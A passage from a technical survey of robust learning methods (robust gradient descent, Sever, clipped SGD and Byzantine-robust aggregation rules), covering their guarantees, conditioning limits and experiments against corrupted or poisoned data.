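3. Combine these gradients with a robust mean estimator to get a single vector g.
4. Move to θ − ηg. If this lies outside the permitted set of parameters, move to the nearest point inside it.

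The fresh batches are used for the proof, because an estimator's guarantee holds with high probability at a θ chosen before the data are drawn. After one step, θ depends on the examples used to compute it, and those examples might be unrepresentative at that θ. Splitting the data avoids this problem but leaves only n/T examples for each estimate. Prasad and colleagues regard the split as a convenience that a more careful proof could probably avoid. *Robust Supervised Learning with Coordinate Gradient Descent* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) avoids splitting by requiring its estimates to be accurate simultaneously at every θ in a bounded set.

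The algorithm in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* splits the data into batches at random, because under strong contamination an adversary who knows the split can concentrate its outliers. With ε = 0.1 and ten batches, it could fill an entire batch with outliers. This problem doesn't arise under Huber contamination, where every batch has about the same share of outliers.

For contaminated data, Prasad and colleagues use a version of Lai and colleagues' recursive halving algorithm. It finds a rough centre one coordinate at a time, then keeps only the gradients in the smallest ball around that centre that holds about (1 − ε)² of them (81% when ε = 0.1). The halving then proceeds as before. In the last dimension, the algorithm averages the points in the shortest interval that holds the same share of the data. If the gradients have bounded fourth moments and the sample is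 large, the error is of order √(ε log d) times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance.

For heavy tails without contamination, they use the geometric median of means, which divides the gradients into 1 + ⌊3.5 log(1/δ)⌋ groups, averages each group, and takes the geometric median of the averages. With δ = 0.001 there are 25 groups. With probability 1 − δ, the error is at most 11√(tr · log(1.4/δ)/n), where tr is the trace of the covariance. For the plain average, Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of √(tr/(nδ)). At δ = 0.001, in units of √(tr/n), the bound is 30 for the geometric median of means and 32 for the plain average, so the large constant removes nearly all of the advantage. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the bounds are 41 and 1,000.

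Grouping also gives some protection against outliers, since each outlier can corrupt only one group. With 25 groups, the estimate tolerates up to 12 outliers, a tiny share of a large sample. If 10% of the examples are outliers (ε = 0.1), the number of groups must exceed a fifth of the number of examples, so each group would have fewer than five members.

### When descent still converges

Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest expected loss. Prasad and colleagues describe a gradient estimator by two numbers, a and b, such that with high probability

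‖g(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ a‖θ − θ*‖ + b

The b part of the error is present even at the solution. The a part grows with the distance from it.

With step size η = 2/(L + μ), an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to θ* by at most (L − μ)/(L + μ). To see this for a quadratic loss, take a direction with curvature h. The step multiplies the distance along it by 1 − ηh, which is furthest from zero when h equals L or μ, and both give the same size. The general case has the same factor. An error in the gradient adds at most η times its length, so one robust step gives

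‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ [(L − μ + 2a)/(L + μ)] · ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + 2b/(L + μ)

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when a < μ. In that case the distance shrinks geometrically until the two terms on the right balance, at

b/(μ − a)

(The theorem in the paper omits the step size from the last term. The proof includes it, and that gives the limit above.)

Suppose L/μ = 10. With a = 0, the factor is 9/11, and it takes about 12 steps to cut the distance tenfold, down to a floor of b/μ. With a = μ/2, the factor is 10/11, the same progress takes about 24 steps, and the floor doubles. As a approaches μ, the bound on the final error goes to infinity. To keep this bound finite, the gradient error must therefore be finite at every step and also shrink fast enough as θ approaches the solution.

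### Why poor conditioning lowers the tolerable share

Linear regression shows where a comes from. Suppose an inlier has input x and response x·θ* + w, where the noise w has variance σ². With squared loss, its gradient at θ is

x(x·(θ − θ*)) − wx

The noise term contributes at most σ²L to the variance in any direction, wherever θ is. The other term contributes up to a constant times L²‖θ − θ*‖², because a model that is far from the solution makes large errors, and these vary from one input to the next. The error of the robust estimate is proportional to the square root of the total variance. Up to constants, this gives

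a ≈ L√(ε log d), b ≈ σ√(Lε log d)

The condition a < μ then becomes

ε < constant × (μ/L)²/log d

which is the limit that Prasad and colleagues state for large samples. The log d comes from recursive halving, and an estimator whose error doesn't grow with the dimension would remove it. The factor (μ/L)² would remain. Raising the condition number from 1 to 10 divides the permitted corruption fraction by 100.

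The mean estimator's breakdown point can be much higher than the learner's. Suppose 95% of the inliers have input (1, 0) and 5% have input (0, 1). Then L is 0.95 and μ is 0.05, and only the rare inputs carry information about the second parameter. An adversary who replaces 5% of the data can remove all of those examples and forge new ones that imply any value for that parameter. The learner's breakdown point is therefore at most 0.05, even if the mean estimator's is one half.

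No algorithm can avoid that. For normally distributed inputs, however, the penalty comes from the method. Rescaling the inputs to have the same variance in every direction would reduce the condition number to 1, but this requires estimating their covariance matrix from corrupted data, which is harder than estimating a mean.

Even in perfectly conditioned regression, starting further from the solution doesn't make the true gradient any clearer, because single-example gradients also vary more. With standard normal inputs and noise of variance 1, the top eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance is 1 + 2‖θ − θ*‖². At a distance of 100 from the solution, the true gradient has length 100, while single-example gradients have a standard deviation of about 141 in that direction.

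Prasad and colleagues conclude that if ε exceeds a constant times ‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√(1 + 2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²), an adversary can keep descent at its starting point θ₀, whatever gradient estimator descent uses. This threshold approaches a constant as θ₀ gets farther from θ*. Their proof infers that the estimate can be zero because its error can be as large as the gradient's length, which does not follow for every estimator. However, they did see such stalls in their experiments.

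Logistic regression avoids this limit because a is zero. The gradient is the input times the difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. That difference never exceeds 1 in size, so the spread of the gradients stays bounded however far θ is from the solution. The tolerable ε is therefore a constant independent of d. For linear regression under heavy tails, poor conditioning also increases the required sample size, because each batch needs at least on the order of (L/μ)²·d·log(T/δ) examples.

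For regression with standard normal inputs, θ* equals the mean of yx, where y is the response, so a single robust mean estimate can approximate θ* without iterating. This estimate is the first step of robust gradient descent from θ = 0 with step size 1. Its error is proportional to √(1 + 2‖θ*‖²), because the gradients at zero are spread out. Later steps estimate means of less variable gradients, which removes the error's dependence on ‖θ*‖.

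### Experiments

For their main regression test, Prasad and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and varied the dimension d from 100 to 500, with 1,000 examples per dimension. Every coordinate of the true θ* was 1. The inliers had standard normal inputs and noise of variance 0.1, while the outliers had inputs d times as large and a response of zero.

They compared robust gradient descent with ordinary least squares and four robust alternatives. TORRENT alternates between fitting the model and keeping the (1 − ε)n examples with the smallest errors. RANSAC fits small random subsets and keeps the fit that agrees with the most examples. The other two were regression with Huber's loss and the single robust estimate of the mean of yx. All five became less accurate as the dimension grew, but robust gradient descent did not. Its error rose about linearly with ε, which is better than the √ε rate the theorem guarantees.

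The setup explains most of the failures. The outliers' inputs are so large that least squares returns a θ near zero, which fits the outliers almost exactly but has an error of about √d, or 10 to 22 over this range. At that θ, in 100 dimensions, the typical residual is about 0.9 for an outlier and 10 for an inlier, so TORRENT keeps the outliers and discards inliers. Huber's loss limits the effect of a large residual on the gradient, but not the effect of the input, which multiplies the residual.

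However, the test is easy for a method that checks the inputs. The outliers' inputs are 100 to 500 times as long as the inliers', so discarding long inputs would have worked as well. The experiment shows that the older regression methods fail on corrupted inputs, but it gives much less evidence about how robust gradient descent would perform on outliers that resemble the inliers, like those that make the geometric median fail.

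When Prasad and colleagues raised ε from 0.1 towards 0.4, convergence slowed, and at a high enough ε the iterates never left the starting point. In a classification test with ε = 0.1, they flipped the labels of one class among the outliers and again enlarged the outliers' inputs. In high dimensions, ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean test label wrong, and a linear support vector machine got about half wrong. The error of robust gradient descent grew gradually with ε.

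The face experiment is closer to a real problem, because nobody designed the outliers to suit a theorem. Prasad and colleagues took photographs of 38 people, 192 × 168 pixels each, and covered parts of them with ten randomly placed squares of 30 × 30 pixels. The squares hide up to 28% of an image. The task was to reconstruct the face as a combination of 20 standard face images, with each pixel serving as one example in a linear regression. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square errors against the original photographs were:

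| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Best possible with the 20 images | 0.05 |
| Robust gradient descent | 0.09 |
| Self-scaled regularised robust regression | 0.13 |
| TORRENT | 0.175 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.21 |

Robust gradient descent removed three quarters of the excess error of least squares, although a linear model describes a face only roughly. Every method failed on some images. The problem has only 20 parameters, so it does not test how the methods behave in high dimensions.

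To test heavy tails, they ran regressions in 128 dimensions with noise from a Pareto distribution, which often produces extreme values. Gradient descent with the geometric median of means had a lower error than least squares, ridge regression, the lasso and two recent robust methods, even with 12 times as many examples as dimensions. As expected, its advantage shrank as the tails got lighter.

### What it costs

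The first drawback is computing time. Each step needs a separate gradient for every example and then a robust estimate of their mean. Ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients. In Anderson and Phillips's tests, recursive halving took hundreds of times as long as a plain average. The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) describes robust gradient descent as typically quite slow in practice, because it relies on gradients from the full data set, and compares it with filtering only at the end of training. An advantage is that the inliers' gradients need to be well behaved only at each θ separately, and the subset of examples that represents them well can differ from one θ to the next. In some settings, this weaker requirement improves the statistical guarantee by logarithmic factors.

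Merad and Gaïffas reduce the computation for linear models by updating one parameter at a time. A robust mean of n single numbers takes about as long to compute as their average. So they estimate one partial derivative robustly, update that parameter immediately, and adjust the n predictions to match, all in time proportional to n. A full pass over d parameters takes about as long as one ordinary gradient step.

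However, their bound on the final excess risk is proportional to the sum of the squared errors of all d partial derivatives. If each one is off by √ε times its standard deviation, the sum is ε times the trace of the gradient covariance, so the bound has the same dimension penalty as other coordinate-wise estimators. Merad and Gaïffas suspect that the method performs better than this bound suggests, because each update can correct an error in the previous one.

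The second drawback is that the user has to supply ε. They can't choose it by ordinary cross-validation, since the held-out data are corrupted too and one outlier can dominate the average loss. A robust average of the loss would also need a value of ε.

Prasad and colleagues instead run a tournament between models trained with different values of ε. For each pair of models, they find the region where the first assigns a higher probability density than the second. They then compare the share of held-out examples in that region with the probability each model assigns to it. If the first model assigns 70%, the second assigns 40%, and 68% of the examples fall there, the first wins. They choose the model that loses the fewest comparisons. Outliers can have little effect because each one, however extreme, counts as just one example inside or outside the region. In the regression tests, the winner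 was about as accurate as a model trained with the true ε. The method requires models that assign probabilities to the data.

It is still standard to assume that the corruption level is known. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) make this assumption for time series in *RobustLDS* and cite five earlier papers that do the same. They also point out that most theory assumes independent inliers. In their time series, each observation helps to predict the next, so one corrupted observation spoils two equations, as the outcome in one and an input in the other.

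### Beyond convex losses

The contraction argument requires positive curvature only where the iterates go. It therefore also applies to a non-convex loss if descent starts close enough to a minimum and stays close to it.

Phase retrieval is the standard example. In fields such as X-ray crystallography, instruments record only the magnitudes of measurements, not their signs or phases. The model is y = (x·θ*)² plus noise, with θ* unknown and x standard normal. The loss has minima at both θ* and −θ*, and its gradient also vanishes at zero. But Buna and Rebeschini (2024) show in *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval* that within a distance ‖θ*‖/9 of either minimum, the curvature lies between 4‖θ*‖² and about 8.1‖θ*‖², so the condition number there is about 2. Robust gradient descent started within that distance tolerates a corruption fraction ε that does not shrink with the dimension.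 It reaches a relative error of order √ε·σ/‖θ*‖², plus sampling error, where σ² is the noise variance.

The difficulty is finding a starting point. Without corruption, one can use the average of the matrices y·xxᵀ. Its expected value has eigenvalue 3‖θ*‖² in the direction of θ* and ‖θ*‖² in every other direction, so the top eigenvector gives the direction of θ*. Buna and Rebeschini estimate this matrix robustly, one column at a time. Each column can have an error of order √ε, and the errors across d columns can combine to √(dε), so this works only if ε is at most of order 1/d. They also give a starting method that tolerates a constant ε, but it uses a robust estimate of a covariance matrix that nobody knows how to compute efficiently. They remark that an efficient robust method for the top eigenvector alone would be enough.

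*Convex Basins* uses such a method and extends the approach to single-index models, where y = f(x·θ*) plus noise for a known function f. Its results cover phase retrieval, the logistic function and tanh, as well as GELU and Swish, two common neural network activation functions that first fall and then rise. The inputs must be standard normal and θ* must have length 1.

Two conditions on f make this work. The curvature at θ* must be positive and change slowly enough nearby, which guarantees a convex basin whose radius r does not depend on the dimension. The second derivative of f² must also be positive on average, which makes θ* the top eigenvector of the expected value of y²·xxᵀ. A robust estimate of that eigenvector has error of order ε^(1/4). If this error is less than r, robust gradient descent starts inside the basin and reduces the error to order σ√ε. The whole procedure takes little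 longer than reading the data.

The tolerated ε again scales with the square of the curvature, for the same reason as in linear regression. Unlike in linear regression, the starting error and the final error must also both be smaller than r. The first condition requires ε to be below a multiple of r⁴. Without the second, the outliers could push the iterates out of the basin.

These limits can be severe. For phase retrieval, the general condition on f gives a radius r of only about 0.03, so r⁴ is about one in a million. Buna and Rebeschini obtain a radius of 1/9 from a direct calculation. The "constant fraction" of corruption in the theorem doesn't depend on the dimension, but the proven constant may be far too small to be useful.

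### One clipped gradient per step

Most large-scale training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a single example or a small batch, so there is no large set of gradients to clean. An alternative that takes little computation is to clip each gradient, which means shortening it to length λ if it is longer than that.

Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, prove what this achieves against an adversary. At each of T steps, the adversary sees the clean gradient and everything that happened before, and may substitute any vector it likes. It can do this at most q times and can't see future samples. The algorithm knows q. The step size starts at η and falls linearly to η/T. The risk R must be convex with curvature at most L, and the start must lie within a known distance D of the solution. If the noise in a clean gradient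 has average squared length at most σ², then with probability at least 1 − δ the final parameters satisfy

R(θ_final) − R(θ*) ≤ 1024·LD²·(ℓ + q)/T + 256·σD·√((ℓ + q)/T), where ℓ = log(8/δ)

For long runs with q = εT, the two terms are of order LD²ε and σD√ε. A version that replaces the square root with a smaller power covers noise with infinite variance.

The adversary has little influence because the algorithm uses a small step size, η = D/(128λ(ℓ + q)). Each corrupted step moves θ by at most ηλ, so all q of them together move it by less than D/128. The drawback is that the clean steps must be just as short.

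Unlike the regression theorem, this guarantee doesn't involve μ, so poor conditioning does not lower the tolerable ε. But it is weaker because it bounds the loss, not the distance to θ*. Its constants are also large. A convex risk with curvature at most L starts at most LD²/2 above its minimum, so the bound improves on not training only if (ℓ + q)/T is below 1/2048, or about 0.05%.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm limited to T such gradients can improve the order of the σD√ε term in general. The hard case in their proof is one-dimensional, so this lower bound doesn't show how the error must depend on the dimension. In their theorem σ² bounds the trace of the noise covariance, while the filter's error depends on the top eigenvalue. When the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, clipping's error therefore has the same extra factor of √d as the geometric median's.

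## Sever: removing outliers after training and training again (2018 to 2019)

Robust gradient descent runs a mean estimator at every step, but most of those runs may be unnecessary. In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) report that when they filtered repeatedly and kept a record of the examples already removed, only a few runs of the filter removed anything. Each run also takes longer than a gradient step. They therefore train the model in the ordinary way, filter at the fitted parameters, and retrain on the remaining examples, repeating until the filter removes nothing more. The first version of *Sever* appeared in March 2018, and the work was independent of that of Prasad and colleagues.

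Users can train with any standard solver, including the fast software that already exists for their problem. If they use stochastic gradient descent, each step still takes little compute because it doesn't need the gradients of the whole data set.

### The algorithm

1. Put all n examples in a set S.
2. Train on S. This gives parameters θ at which the average gradient over S is zero, or nearly so.
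3. Compute the gradient of each example in S at θ, and subtract the average.
4. Find the direction v along which these centred gradients vary most. It is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred gradient per row.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ, the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
6. If the average score is at most cσ², return θ and stop. Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the inliers' gradients in any direction, and c is a constant greater than 1.
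7. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between 0 and the largest score, remove every example that scores at or above it, and return to step 2.

Steps 6 and 7 form a separate algorithm in the paper, which is essentially the randomised filter for means. (The printed version compares the sum of the scores with cσ, but the proof needs the average score and σ². *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), which uses Sever in reinforcement learning, prints the test in the corrected form.)

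Linear regression shows how a round works. Suppose there are 5,000 inliers, each with a 500-dimensional standard normal input x. Their responses are x·θ* with almost no noise, and θ* has length 1. An adversary adds 500 outliers, all with input 10θ* and response −1. At θ = 0, an inlier's gradient is −(x·θ*)x, which averages −θ*, while each outlier's gradient is 10θ*. The inliers' gradients sum to about −5,000θ* and the outliers' to 5,000θ*. These sums nearly cancel, so least squares returns approximately θ = 0, a model that predicts zero for every input.

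Every outlier's gradient has a component of 10 along θ*, and therefore a score of 100. The inliers' scores average 3. The average score over all the examples is 11.8, compared with about 0.9 in any perpendicular direction, so v points along θ*. The filter removes each example with probability proportional to its score. The outliers' scores sum to 50,000 and the inliers' to 15,000, so the filter removes, in expectation, more than three outliers for every inlier. Once the outliers are gone, retraining recovers θ*. The inliers' gradients are almost zero there, and the algorithm stops.

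### Why each round makes progress or certifies the fit

If the average score is large, the filter removes at least as many outliers as inliers in expectation, just as it does for means.

If the average score is small, the fit is good. Let β be the share of outliers in S and λ the average score, which is the top eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance. By the lemma behind filtering, the inliers' average gradient lies within √(βλ)/(1 − β) of the average over S. The average over S is zero after training, so the length of the inliers' average gradient is at most this bound, which is of order σ√ε when λ is at most cσ². With enough data, the inliers' average is close to the true gradient ∇R(θ), so θ is nearly stationary for the true risk. In the example, the bound at θ = 0 is 1.14 and the true gradient has length 1.

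The filter must also not discard too many inliers. The number of outliers still in S plus the number of inliers already removed starts at εn or less and does not rise in expectation, so with probability at least 9/10 this total never exceeds 10εn. In that case the algorithm removes at most 11εn examples in all.

The proof also requires two thirds of the data to remain, which this bound guarantees only if ε is at most 1/33, or about 3%. Diakonikolas and colleagues say only that ε must be below some constant. Mukhoty, Dey and Kar (2022) point out in *Corruption-tolerant Algorithms for Generalized Linear Models* that the Sever paper gives no explicit breakdown point.

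The proof's stopping rule, which uses c = 12, is also very cautious. In the example, the inliers' gradients have variance 2 at θ = 0, so σ² is at least 2 and the threshold would be at least 24. The average score is only 11.8, so Sever would stop immediately and return the useless model.

Like the filter for means, Sever takes at most n rounds. The University of Washington lecture gives a better bound, of order d after some preprocessing. As far as the lecturer knows, it is still an open question whether polylogarithmically many rounds are enough, although a few seem to suffice in practice.

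### The guarantee and the data it needs

The main theorem assumes that some set of at least (1 − ε)n examples meets two conditions at every permitted θ:

- The variance of its gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
- Its average gradient lies within σ√ε of ∇R(θ).

With probability at least 9/10, Sever then returns a θ at which the true gradient has length at most γ + O(σ√ε), where γ is the length of the average gradient at which the solver stops. This bound does not depend on the dimension. If θ lies on the edge of the permitted set, the bound applies only to directions that stay inside the set.

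For a convex risk, a small gradient means the risk is close to its minimum. If the permitted set has radius r, the excess risk is of order r(σ√ε + γ). If the curvature is also at least μ, the excess risk is of order (σ²ε + γ²)/μ, which is proportional to ε when γ is negligible.

The theorem also covers non-convex losses, but there a stationary point may be a bad solution. In phase retrieval, for example, the gradient vanishes at θ = 0, so returning zero would satisfy the theorem. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (2024) extends robust guarantees to second-order stationary points, which exclude such saddle points and local maxima when the curvature there is clearly negative. In many tractable non-convex problems, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum.

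In linear regression, the gradients spread out as θ moves away from θ*, so no single small σ works everywhere. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run Sever several times, each time on a smaller region around the last answer. The regions shrink only if μ is at least a constant times L√ε. The largest tolerable ε is therefore proportional to (μ/L)², as in robust gradient descent, but without the factor of log d. If the inputs are well conditioned and the noise has variance 1, the final distance to θ* is of order √ε.

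The regression theorem requires a sample of order d⁵/ε². For 500 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ examples, while the experiments used 5,000. The requirement comes from a crude step in the proof, where the share of examples on one side of every flat boundary must match the true probability to within ε/d². Matching to within δ takes about d/δ² examples, so δ = ε/d² gives d⁵/ε².

Support vector machines and logistic regression need only about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, but their guarantee is weaker, with excess loss of order ε^(1/4), up to a logarithmic factor for logistic regression. The best θ may be very long, so the proof limits its length to r ≈ ε^(−1/4), which makes r√ε about ε^(1/4). The proof also assumes that few inputs lie close to any flat boundary, so that shortening θ increases the loss only slightly.

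For general smooth losses, the paper's guarantee requires a sample size of order dK²/(σ²ε), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the largest distance between a single example's gradient and the true gradient. If the gradients vary equally in all d coordinates, K is at least σ√d, so the required sample size is at least of order d²/ε. If the gradients are unbounded, the required sample size is infinite.

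In *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024) argue that the proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, and they add a term dK⁴/σ⁴ to the sample size. The extra term looks avoidable, because it comes from bounding an average of squares, and a multiplicative Chernoff bound for nonnegative variables gives the original sample size.

Their own algorithm is a clearer improvement. For convex risks it achieves the same excess risk, of order rσ√ε, with only about d/ε examples. With 500 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 5,000 instead of at least 2.5 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. It goes back to filtering at every step, but first rounds θ to the nearest point on a fine grid, so the data need to be representative only at the grid points. Sever never restores an example it has removed, so it needs one subset that is representative everywhere.

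### Experiments on drug and spam data

The experiments used a simpler version of Sever, without σ or a random threshold. Each round removes a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest scores, and the number of rounds is set in advance. Diakonikolas and colleagues compared it with training on all the data, with RANSAC, and with four methods that also remove examples and retrain but use other scores: the input's distance from the mean, the loss, the length of the gradient, and the gradient's distance from the average gradient. They gave the percentage of outliers relative to the clean data, so 10% means ε is about 0.09.

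For regression, they used synthetic data like those in the example above and a drug-discovery data set of 4,084 examples with 410 inputs each, keeping 1,000 examples for testing. They designed outliers to make ridge regression return zero, then tuned them to get past the alternatives to Sever. Each removal method ran for four rounds and discarded twice as many examples as there were outliers. With 10% outliers in the drug data, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, modestly better than the best alternative's 1.51. The worst alternative's error was 2.33, and the error on clean data was 1.23. When they tuned the attack against Sever instead, Sever's error stayed fairly small.

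Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly inliers and so increased the outliers' share. The regression example shows how this happens. At θ = 0, the examples compare as follows:

| Quantity used as the score | Each outlier | Median inlier | Inliers above the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 10 | 22 | practically all |
| Size of the prediction error | 1 | 0.67 | 32% |
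| Length of the gradient | 10 | 15 | 65% |
| Size of the gradient's component along v | 10 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

An inlier's gradient is long because it has 500 coordinates, but it points in a nearly random direction. The outliers' gradients are shorter but all point the same way. Distance from the average gradient doesn't help identify the outliers, because that average is zero after training. The losses are misleading because training has already shifted the model towards the outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data, where the outliers' input distances and losses lay well within the inliers' range but their Sever scores stood out clearly.

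With fewer outliers, each one needs a longer input or a larger error to cancel the inliers' gradients, which makes it easier to spot. This probably explains why the attack worked only when outliers made up more than about 2% of the synthetic data or 5% of the drug data.

The spam experiment trained a linear support vector machine on emails from the Enron corporation, with 4,137 training examples, 1,035 test examples and 5,116 input features. The attacks came from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which showed that well-coordinated outliers need not have a high loss. One of its methods first chooses a bad model and then places outliers where that model fits them well.

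Diakonikolas and colleagues tried 96 settings of the attack. With 1% outliers, Sever's worst test error was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives. The error on clean data was 3%. No single attack defeated all the alternatives, but each alternative failed badly on at least one attack.

These comparisons relied on some information that a user would lack. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the removal methods the share of outliers and used clean data to choose the strength of regularisation. They also reported RANSAC's best result on the test data, which gave it a further advantage.

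### Outliers masked by other outliers

With 3% outliers in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. The error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks Diakonikolas and colleagues looked at, but much higher on the other six.

The cause was the support vector machine's loss, which is zero and has zero gradient for any example that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. In the first round, some outliers had enormous scores, but the corrupted model classified others correctly, so Sever could not detect them from their gradients. After Sever removed the first group and retrained, the new model misclassified some of the remaining outliers, which then had high scores. Sever had been set to run for only two rounds, too few to remove them all. With three rounds, and a smaller share removed in each, the error was at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

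However, Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing the errors on clean test data. Someone with only corrupted data would not know how many rounds to run. The theoretical version has a stopping test for this, but the user then has to supply σ.

### Limits and later tests

Diakonikolas and colleagues name two main limits. The first is that Sever assumes the inliers' gradients have a small variance in every direction, but real data often have a large natural variance in a few directions. The top singular vector may align with one of these, so that Sever removes unusual inliers and leaves outliers that lie in another direction. Raising σ to allow for the natural variance weakens the guarantee in every direction. Anderson and Phillips later found the same weakness when they applied the filter for means to language-model vectors.

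The second limit is the √ε rate. Halving the bound on the gradient error requires cutting the share of outliers to a quarter. Gao and colleagues prove that the corresponding rate for the excess risk of convex problems is the best possible if one knows only that the gradients' covariance is bounded. In 2019, mean estimators with a faster rate relied on normally distributed data or very slow computations. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes polynomial-time estimators whose errors from corruption are close to the theoretical limit for broad classes of distributions.

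Osama, Zachariah and Stoica (2019), in *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning*, object that there is no practical way to choose Sever's threshold. They compared Sever with their own method, which gives less weight to examples with high losses and needs only an upper bound on ε. In a regression with ten inputs and 40 examples, a fifth of them with heavy-tailed noise, the two methods performed about equally well, and both cut the error of least squares by almost half.

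One paper compared Sever with its own method on a logistic regression with two inputs and a tight cluster of mislabelled outliers. Sever's decision boundary shifted towards the cluster, and the paper's method did better. But the paper set Sever's upper bound on the share of outliers at 30%, when the true share was 5%. The practical version of Sever removes a fixed share of the data, so this setting probably made it discard many inliers.

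Mukhoty and colleagues developed a method for data in which only the labels are corrupted. It weights each example by how probable its label is under the current model, starting with a wide distribution that treats all examples alike and gradually narrowing it. For linear regression, it needs about d log d examples instead of d⁵, and it recovers θ* exactly, if the clean labels have no noise. Its guarantees do not cover forged inputs like those in the drug experiment.

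*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested Sever on classifiers of handwritten digits, with poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. The attack lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.79 percentage points without a defence and by 2.13 points with Sever. Removing the examples with the highest loss reduced the drop to 2.56 points, and removing those with the greatest estimated influence on the model reduced it to 2.45. On two neural networks, Sever was again the best defence but recovered only about an eighth of the lost accuracy. The attack was not designed to evade Sever, and the paper suggests that an attack that also limited the top singular value of the gradients might evade it.

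## Corrupted machines: simpler ways of combining gradients (2017 onwards)

Filtering and Sever need all the training data in one place. In distributed training, a central server holds the model and n machines hold the data. At each step the server sends θ to every machine. Each machine computes the average gradient over its own examples and sends it back, and the server combines the n gradients into one and uses it to update θ. Hospitals or phone owners can train a shared model this way without handing over their records.

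Some machines may crash, run faulty software or belong to an attacker. A Byzantine machine is one that may send any message. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Here f of the n machines are Byzantine, so ε = f/n. The server has an upper bound on f but no list of the Byzantine machines.

A Byzantine machine can choose a new vector at every step, after seeing what the honest machines sent. An adversary who corrupts examples must instead choose them before training starts, and the model then determines those examples' gradients. Each honest vector is an average over many examples, which helps the server because the average is less noisy than a single example's gradient. But the server may have only 100 vectors to compare, each with 10,000 coordinates or many more.

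### Krum, medians and trimming

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) shows that no linear combination of the machines' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine machine. If the server computes Σλᵢxᵢ with fixed weights λᵢ and the last machine is Byzantine, that machine can produce any result v by sending (v − the sum of the other terms)/λₙ.

They proposed Krum instead, which returns one of the n vectors unchanged:

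1. For each vector, find the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. Give it a score equal to its average squared distance from them.
3. Return the vector with the lowest score.

At least n − 2f of any vector's n − f closest neighbours are honest, so a bad vector can get the lowest score only if it is close to many honest ones. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, where m is usually n − f.

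The other common rules are the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which here drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate. To find the geometric median, the server starts from a guess and averages the vectors, weighting each by one over its distance from the guess. It then uses this average as the new guess and repeats.

Suppose five machines each send one number, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 50, and f = 1, with the 50 coming from the corrupted machine. The average of the four honest numbers is 1.175, and the average of all five is 10.94. Krum's scores for the first four are 0.0525, 0.0275, 0.0225 and 0.0725, so it returns 1.2, which has the lowest score. Both medians also return 1.2. The trimmed mean is 1.233. MultiKrum with m = 4 drops only the 50 and returns 1.175.

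### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common yardstick for these rules. A robust aggregation rule F has robustness coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average over S. The inequality must hold for every such S because the server does not know which one contains the honest machines.

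The coefficient matters because the error of the trained model is proportional to it. Suppose the honest gradients' average squared distance from their own mean never exceeds G². Then after T steps of size 1/L, Allouah and colleagues guarantee a θ at which the squared length of the honest machines' average gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. They obtain the following coefficients, up to numerical constants:

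| Rule | Order of κ | Value for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | [f/(n−2f)] · [1 + f/(n−2f)] | 0.14 |
| Krum | 1 + f/(n−2f) | 1.13 |
| Coordinate-wise median, geometric median | [1 + f/(n−2f)]² | 1.27 |
| Best possible | f/(n−2f) | 0.125 |

When f is small compared with n, the trimmed mean's coefficient is of order f/n, but the others stay near a constant because a median can differ from the mean even if every machine is honest. For example, if 49 machines send 0 and 51 send 1, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.51, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

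No rule can guarantee a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f machines send 0 and f send 1. If the machines sending 1 are bad, the honest machines agree exactly, so the rule must return 0 for κ to be finite. But if f of the machines sending 0 are bad instead, the honest average is f/(n − f) and the honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², so the squared error from returning 0 is f/(n − 2f) times the variance.

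*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) comes close to this limit with a version of Huber's estimator for vectors. The server starts from a guess and subtracts it from every vector. It shortens the longest differences to the length of the 2f-th longest, adds up all the differences, divides the sum by n − f and moves the guess by the result. The server repeats these steps, and after enough rounds the coefficient is 2f/(n−3f), or 0.29 in the example, with no hidden constant. The method requires f to be below n/3.

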